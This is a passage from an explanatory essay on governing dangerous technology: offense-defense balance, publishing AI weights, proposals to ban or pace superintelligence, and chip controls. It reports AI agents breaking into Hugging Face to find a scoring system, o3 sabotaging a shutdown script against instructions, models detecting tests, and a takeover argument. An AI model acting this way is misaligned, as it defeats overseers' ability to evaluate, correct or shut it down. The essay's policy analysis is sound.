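| Wide access prevents a monopoly | Strong | Some | Strong, if people can afford to use it |
| Bans drive work into secrecy | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Defenses come from the same research | Strong, at least for defenders | Often strong | Usually weak |

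### Drexler's shields and Joy's answer

Drexler thought people would respond too slowly to stop dangerous replicators. In *Engines of Creation* he proposed "active shields", automated defenses that would find and destroy dangerous replicators of every kind, somewhat like white blood cells.

Joy compared this with President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defenses, at vast expense, might let through only a few percent of missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Letting through a few percent could be even worse with replicators. If a shield destroyed 990 out of 1,000 and then stopped, the ten survivors would need only seven doublings to exceed 1,000 again. But an active shield would keep working, and it would succeed as long as it destroyed replicators faster than they could copy themselves.

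Joy's more serious objection was that the shield could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2024, when the company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software and crashed about 8.5 million computers. People are far better off with an immune system than without one, despite autoimmune disease. But when one person's immune system fails, everyone else survives, which might not be true if a shield covering the planet failed.

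future4earth's *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that such a shield would eventually have to replicate itself in order to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers. This makes Joy's objection stronger, since the shield would then share the most dangerous property of the thing it was fighting. Freitas's cleaning robots would avoid this problem because they couldn't reproduce, but people would have to build about 88,000 tonnes of them in advance.

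Joy went too far when he extended the objection to every shield against genetics and robotics. It applies well to a machine that decides on its own what to destroy, but not to an air filter, which just stops cleaning the air if it breaks.

### Computer viruses and real ones

Kurzweil considered computer viruses a small test that the world had already passed. When they appeared, some people feared that they would eventually destroy the networks they infected, but programmers developed defenses. He estimated in 2000 that the damage was much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks.

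An obvious objection to Kurzweil's argument is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He thought this helped his case, because people release viruses more readily when they are unlikely to kill, and respond to them less urgently. He expected a far more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale.

That may be true, but even an intense response takes time. A programmer can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers overnight, and a company can erase an infected machine and restore it from a backup. The response to COVID-19 was about as intense as any in history, but the West still took nearly 11 months after the genome was published to authorize its first fully tested vaccine. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused at least 3 million deaths in 2020.

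If an outbreak begins with 100 cases and doubles every five days, there will be about 100,000 cases after 50 days and 100 million after 100 days. Halving the time needed for a vaccine from 100 days to 50 would therefore prevent nearly all of these cases, but much of the time saved would be lost if the germ spread before anyone noticed it.

Even computer networks are less reassuring than Kurzweil's figure suggests. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

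### Should experiments be as free as books?

In January 2001 the World Economic Forum invited Joy and the physicist Freeman Dyson to debate whether technology was out of control. The organizers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position. He published his account of the debate in The New York Review of Books in 2003.

Dyson relied on *Areopagitica*, the poet John Milton's 1644 speech addressed to the English Parliament against requiring printers to get a license for each book. Milton admitted that books could be dangerous, and Dyson pointed out that religious ideas had helped cause the wars of that century. But Milton wanted the authorities to act against a book only after it had done harm. He also argued that vice and virtue are made of the same material, so removing one removes the other. Dyson suggested reading the speech with the word "experiment" in place of "book".

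Dyson's comparison with Milton has two weaknesses. First, a harmful book has to persuade its readers, and its opponents can publish a reply, but a germ can do harm without persuading anyone. Punishment afterward also works only if the harm is limited and the person responsible cares about being punished. Second, Milton was defending publication, while Dyson used his words to defend permission to do the work itself. A country could let people print whatever they liked and still license dangerous laboratories.

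Dyson didn't apply Milton's rule consistently. He praised the biologists who paused gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s and then forbade the most dangerous ones before anybody had done them. He also thought the ban on biological weapons was worth having even though the Soviet Union had broken it, because it gives other countries legal grounds to act when they discover a weapons program. He did oppose censorship of scientific inquiry by governments or international bodies.

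Joy's proposals, as Dyson quoted them, included making companies insure themselves against the harm they cause. That is partly the kind of remedy Milton favored, since liability applies after the damage. Joy and Dyson disagreed most about whether anyone should forbid the pursuit of knowledge itself. According to *Weapons and Hope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Dyson thought, as Dertouzos did, that people can't judge a technology in advance and should deal with dangers as they emerge.

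### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Whether open development protects people depends heavily on the *offense–defense balance*, which is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it. The idea comes from military studies. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat $1 million of defenses, the balance is three to one in the defender's favor.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance between offense and defense can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless if the attacker can walk around it, but a wall twice as long might keep the attacker out. They suggest that France might have done better against Germany in 1940 if both countries had spent twice as much, because France could then have extended its border fortifications.

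Their model of hacking is useful for thinking about AI. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find A of them and defenders enough to find D, each at random. Defenders fix what they find, so the expected number of flaws left for attackers to use is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The middle column below shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides put in equal effort. The last column uses the same formula for a hospital that installs only half the fixes.

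| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if everyone installs every fix | Usable against a hospital that installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once defenders are finding more than half of the flaws, further effort helps defenders. AI could eventually make well-maintained software very safe if it finds flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI tools might also tend to find the same flaws for both sides, which would help defenders further.

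A hospital that lags behind in security becomes less safe as attackers get better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organizations in this position. It cites earlier research suggesting that attackers choose targets where a successful break-in is likely to pay. Making the leading companies nearly impossible to hack could therefore leave everyone else worse off.

Attackers can also use AI against the defenders' AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) divides the effect of one more unit of attacking AI by the effect of one more unit of defending AI, so a ratio above 1 favors the attacker. Attacking AI strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective, and the second effect grows with the amount of AI the defender uses. For example, the ratio might be 0.9 without the second effect. If the defender has four units of AI and one more unit of attacking AI makes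 each of them 5 percent less effective, the ratio rises to 1.1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough for heavy spending to favor the defender in the end:

1. An attack fails wherever the defender has full protection.
2. With enough resources, the defender can fully protect every weak point.
3. With fewer resources, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
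4. The whole attack does almost no harm if it does almost none at each point, but does real harm if it succeeds at any of them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, since interceptors miss and interfere with one another. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship, then ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten.

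Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with germs to future work, but their conditions are helpful there too. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for every germ somebody might design, so protecting people one germ at a time fails the second condition. But germs reach people by only a few routes, so clean air or good protective masks work against many germs at once. The fourth condition is also a problem, because a contagious germ that gets through one gap can spread to everyone.

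*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including spending, damage and difficulty. It concludes that finding ways to help defenders is probably more useful than asking which side is ahead.

### Speeding up defenses

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people should speed up defensive technologies, especially those that spread power instead of concentrating it. He calls this program d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin 2025, *d/acc: one year later*). It is a form of differential technological development with an added condition about who controls the resulting technology.

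Buterin lists as defenses open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Cleaner air is the best of these against an unknown germ, because it can work before anybody has identified the germ. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infections. Cutting transmission by 40 percent reduces that to about 58. The outbreak still grows, but people have much more time to make a vaccine.

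Buterin also argues that civilization usually fixes the problems its technology creates, as it did with smog and the hole in the ozone layer. But those problems got worse over years or decades, so people could study the damage while they worked on a remedy. His program doesn't depend entirely on this optimism. Coinlive reports that, alongside defensive technology, he supports making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm, and building a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism into industrial computer hardware as a way to slow dangerous technology.

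In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should respond to catastrophic risks from AI mainly through resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They oppose nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands. They observe that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so scanning incoming mail may be a better way to stop the theft.

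Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists their four kinds of resilience:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity that defenses need
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that work only if AI stays under human control

The last kind depends on something that many people worried about advanced AI dispute.

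In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A barrier that stops 97 percent of attacks is about as good as five independent defenses that each stop half. But if somebody steals the technology, the single barrier stops nothing, whereas losing one of the five defenses only raises the share of successful attacks from 3 to 6 percent. This is a strong argument for having several defenses but a weaker one against nonproliferation, which could be one of them. If the barrier and the five defenses were all independent, only about 0.1 percent of attacks would succeed.

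According to Downes, the essay also objects that extraordinary interventions restrict people over harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal government. The first objection is weak when the catastrophe would be irreparable. The essay says the main difficulty with its own approach, resilience, is that many more people must act and invest. A government can regulate five AI companies more easily than it can make every hospital install its updates. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience for this kind of reason, and warn that leaders who neglect it may later take harsher measures that work less well. That warning is fair, but it also suggests that the defenses may not be ready when people need them.

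### Publishing AI models

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it and change it. Users can keep private data on their own machines, and nobody can cut off their access. But the company can't take the model back or watch how people use it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

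Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations. Because the model was running on a service that Anthropic monitored, the company could investigate, ban the accounts and warn the victims. It couldn't have done any of this if the hackers had been running their own copy.

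The danger of publishing a model also depends on what people can already get. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking before publishing its weights. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable test for a single release, but small gains compound over many releases. If each of ten releases made an attacker 5 percent more capable than the one before, the attacker would end up 63 percent more capable.

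Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The resulting models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing material, and their other abilities didn't noticeably decline. However, they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a question. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

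Filtering may work less well for hacking than for knowledge about particular germs, because hacking depends heavily on general programming and reasoning skills that few developers would want to remove. People who defend networks use many of the same skills as hackers, so a filter that worked perfectly would make the model less useful to them too. In either case, anyone with the model's weights can try to train the missing material back in.

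The strongest open models were still some months behind the strongest closed ones in late 2026. If companies let defenders use a closed model during those months, defenders can fix many flaws before attackers have an open model equally good at finding them. In the program with 100 flaws, attackers who find 10 are left with 9 usable flaws if defenders have already fixed 10, but only 5 if they have fixed 50.

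A head start helps less in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxins designed with a weaker one. It warns that the spread of models may be unacceptably dangerous in fields like this, where attackers have a natural advantage. The head start may also disappear if models approach a limit on how well they can do a task, because those behind will then catch up.

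Publishing weights also gives only limited protection against concentrated power. Someone with one rented server can run a few copies of a model, while a large company can run many thousands and may have a better model that it hasn't released.

### When openness protects

Openness protects people best when defenders can act on what they learn faster than attackers can, and when the people at risk actually receive the protection. It also helps if the first failure is small enough to learn from. Openness protects poorly when one release could do permanent damage, or when few defenses can be built, as with mirror bacteria. Publishing a dangerous recipe is also a bad idea if attackers couldn't easily discover it themselves, especially if defenders can share it privately.

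| Case | Let anyone develop it? | Publish the results? | Distribute it freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Yes | Yes, with time to fix serious flaws first | Yes |
| Air filters and germ detectors | Yes | Yes, apart from ways to evade them | Yes |
| More contagious viruses | No, licensed laboratories at most | Warnings, but not methods | No |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Evidence of the danger, but not instructions | No |
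| An AI model that adds little to what attackers can already do | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| An AI model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic germ | Only with strong security | Safety findings, but not weights | No |

Software researchers have a compromise between secrecy and publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Taking the same approach with a dangerous germ would mean withholding the details until people had developed a vaccine and distributed it worldwide, which could take years.

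## Advanced AI: prohibition, a slower pace, or continued competition

Advanced AI is harder to hold back than mirror bacteria because it already brings large benefits and some of the world's richest companies are competing to improve it. Some people want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Others want to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. President Trump and his allies want American companies to keep competing at full speed.

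### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter asking for a six-month pause. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", according to a draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026). No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

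In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition is narrower than the 2023 letter's proposal because it covers only superintelligence, but it could last much longer. It is technically a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or how anyone would recognize superintelligence before building it.

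Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most forceful case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, without knowing what it will end up pursuing.
2. A system that behaves well in training may behave very differently once it is powerful enough to have new options.
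3. A superintelligence could get nearly anything it wanted, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with resources that people need to live.
4. People would get only one try, because they couldn't correct a superintelligence that resisted correction.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so it wouldn't matter which company or country built it first.

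There is good evidence for the first premise, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate the second, since OpenAI never intended them to look for the scoring system. The weakest step is from "may behave very differently" to near-certain extinction. Training methods could improve, and people might learn from the failures of weaker systems how to handle stronger ones. But extinction doesn't have to be nearly certain to justify a ban, since lowering the risk by a few percentage points could justify a delay of several years even for people alive today.

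### Bills to prohibit superintelligence

ControlAI, a London campaign group, has taken the case to legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has since put forward a bill with the same aim, though bills from individual members rarely pass without government support.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements to prevent anyone else from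 building superintelligence.

The bill would punish people who violate the ban with up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the announcement calls the "corporate death penalty". Liability does little to deter a company that could never pay for a disaster, but these penalties would apply to the attempt, before any disaster happened.

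The definition is the bill's main weakness. It sets very different thresholds, covering AI that surpasses human intelligence, AI that could overthrow human governments, and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script even when instructed to allow the shutdown, and nobody thinks o3 was a superintelligence. Read literally, the definition might therefore extend a permanent ban to models that people already use. The agency could avoid this by having developers remove the dangerous ability. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, assigns the agency to supervise such removals, including of a model's ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. But removing that ability could also make models less useful for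 defending networks.

Sanders and Casar announced the bill without releasing its full text, and it was unclear how much support it would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Slowing down without stopping

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down, and he linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from that summer. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei wrote that studying them to learn about the risks of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

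That point is fair for laboratory research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write rules and train inspectors, work that takes years however capable the models are.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies now need to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but behaved no better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

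He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. They might need exemptions from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

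NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* suggests that the limits might work as checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. For example, a company whose model could break into well-defended networks might have to show that the model stays inside its test environment.

In November Amodei added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. For the speed limit, he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, so that people have time to study the new model first. Anthropic said that it would start with a 14-day wait and that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

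He also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly even if they followed the rules. He still considers stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build it first, that the benefits are very large, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

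### Is 14 days enough, and who would check?

Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, compared it to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If AI needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

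Outsiders also can't confirm that Anthropic has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work. Anthropic published the essay 11 days after its shares began trading. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing that October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing is good evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't show how much difference the delay made.

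Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and OpenAI has made the same commitment as Anthropic. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that neither company has given evaluators the access an employee would have, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Concern about intellectual property also limited what METR could publish about Hugging Face. Evaluators who need a company's permission to enter also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Bank supervisors don't have that incentive, because a bank can't legally refuse to let them in.

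Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, makes the more basic argument that the companies shouldn't set their own pace at all, because nobody elected them and everyone would bear the consequences if they chose badly. Amodei partly agrees. He is asking Congress for binding rules and says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But until Congress acts, the companies set the pace anyway, and a company that slows down voluntarily is still better than one that doesn't. Karpf's objection is strongest against treating voluntary promises as a reason to delay legislation.

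### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives no numbers for these limits and names nobody to enforce them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure such a limit.

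Companies build a large AI model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text, one token at a time. In *reinforcement learning*, it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training rewards success. Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ each time, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

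L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. These increases are small compared with the changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

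Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He also thinks AI could produce many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

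Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections to this measure.

His first point is that the measure misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models on log-perplexity and on an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses, with figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

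| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's models hardly improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone watching only log-perplexity would have concluded that very little was happening.

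Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model, which could make its score look worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

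Kaplan's company also found that its models with more pretraining did better on an automated test for misaligned behavior. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If the test reflects how the models really behave, a limit on pretraining could result in worse-behaved AI. But stronger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may not be real.

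Pachocki had acknowledged that log-perplexity misses later training and is hard to compare across companies, and he proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan's objections are therefore much stronger against a single limit than against Pachocki's whole proposal. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. However, a company can take these measurements only after it has built the model, whereas it can forecast log-perplexity before a training run. A workable limit probably needs both kinds of measurement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would track AI's share of the work of building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

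### The case for continuing to race

President Trump rejected a slowdown on September 13, the day after Amodei called for one. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted the need for some regulation without saying what kind, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who he said described things that won't happen. He later wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying that Americans shouldn't be afraid of AI but that it carries risks.

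Trump argues that the dangers are exaggerated, that existing law can handle them, and that an American slowdown would mainly benefit China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that some of Trump's allies also call the companies' warnings self-serving.

People who say "whoever wins AI wins" assume that the winner can control what it has built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner can't control it and everyone loses. Existing law can punish a company after a break-in, as California is trying to do, but punishment after the fact is no help if nobody survives the disaster.

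The charge of self-interest deserves more attention. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to making the regulators trustworthy. A 90-day wait wouldn't affect a small startup until it built one of the world's most advanced models. Expensive audits could still discourage it from trying, and established companies usually have more influence over how regulators write such rules. But the charge of self-interest doesn't settle whether the danger is real. It is also a poor objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would hurt the leading companies most.

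China's foreign ministry also criticized efforts to curb AI out of fear and said countries should develop it openly and inclusively. It warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI worldwide. In that statement, the ministry neither offered to slow down nor ruled out an agreement. The two governments have since taken small steps, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.

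### Would China take the lead?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual assumption that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed if American ones slowed down. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese companies save effort by training their models on the output of American ones, adopting methods that Americans have already shown to work, and using published research and stolen secrets.

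If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Slowing American research itself would use up some of the lead. Even then, if Chinese companies progressed at only half their current speed without new American models to learn from, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap.

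These estimates give good reason to think that the United States could slow down modestly without an agreement and still keep its lead. They give much less support to a permanent American ban, because a country that keeps developing AI will eventually overtake one that has stopped. The estimates also depend on how China responds, since its government might spend far more on AI if it saw a chance to take the lead.

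### Enforcing a limit through chips

A ban or limit on the pace of AI development that covers several countries needs a way to detect cheating, and tracking chips is the most promising one. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Governments could register chips as they leave the factory and inspect the data centers that hold large numbers of them, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location, and Amodei supports it.

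Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit is far below the tens of thousands of chips that the most advanced models now need, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months.

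Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows how many would be enough later, for different rates of improvement.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | Time until 8 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 29,600 | 13,200 | 23 years |
| 3 times | 3,700 | 410 | 8.6 years |
| 10 times | 100 | 1 | 4.1 years |

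At the middle rate, a country that had hidden 1,000 chips could train the model after a little over four years. Controls on chips therefore delay training, and the length of the delay depends on whether algorithms keep improving. AI may be speeding up this improvement. A METR employee, speaking personally, said that more efficient use of computing power seems to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

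Fixed limits on computing power are already going out of date. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, many of them far less.

This is why some proposals for a ban would also forbid research into better algorithms. Such research is much harder to police, because a researcher can work out a new method on an ordinary computer. Forbidding it would also mean giving up knowledge, the most controversial part of Joy's proposal. And chip controls can't recall a model once somebody has published its weights.

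### Stopping, and deciding when to go on

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. "Red-lighting" means halting further progress, while "green-lighting" means approving the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks a wiser world would restrain AI a good deal, but he expects green-lighting to be especially difficult between countries.

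Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly need to know that nobody is training a forbidden model, but to approve a new model they have to examine how it works. If American and Chinese experts did this together, each side would probably have to reveal methods that the other could copy. The two countries could put off deciding how to approve new models, but if hidden projects kept advancing, they might have to decide quickly. They would also have to let safety research continue during the halt, and much of it requires access to powerful models.

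Carlsmith also argues that rival countries, like rival labs, may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If both go slowly, the eventual risk is 10 percent. Suppose the country values a future that it leads at 1, a future shared with its rival at 0.7 and extinction at 0. Rushing alone is worth 0.5 to it, while going slowly together is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Each country would therefore go slowly if it trusted the other to, but rush if it expected the other to rush.

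Several AI leaders have said this about themselves. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. But the result changes if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A government that put the risk of rushing at 2 percent would value rushing alone at 0.98, and it would not slow down whatever its rival promised.

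Carlsmith worries most about how an agreement could change the balance of power. An international body that decided who may build advanced AI might end up controlling the only advanced AI. Restraint could also help authoritarian governments if they cheated or didn't take part. A badly designed pause could provoke a backlash, or end in the sudden leap forward that Bostrom warned about. He thinks these dangers might sometimes make restraint the worse choice, even when there is still a serious risk of losing control of AI.

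He is more hopeful about rules within a single country. An airline or a nuclear power company must convince an independent authority that it is safe, and he thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company whose mistake could kill everyone. Internationally, he would start by "building the brakes", by which he means that countries should prepare to slow AI down before they agree that they need to. Keeping track of chips, for example, would help enforce a ban, a limit on the pace of development, or the export controls that many supporters of competition already want.

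### The disagreements about facts

The three positions differ partly about values, such as how much freedom or national power is worth. But they also make different predictions.

| Question | Prohibition | Pacing | Continued competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build superintelligence safely? | Not with current methods | Probably, with enough care | Yes, and the warnings are exaggerated |
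| What would an extra year or two achieve? | Far too little | A large reduction in risk | Mainly a chance for China to catch up |
| Would China hold back? | It has the same reason to as everyone else | Perhaps, if others could check | No |
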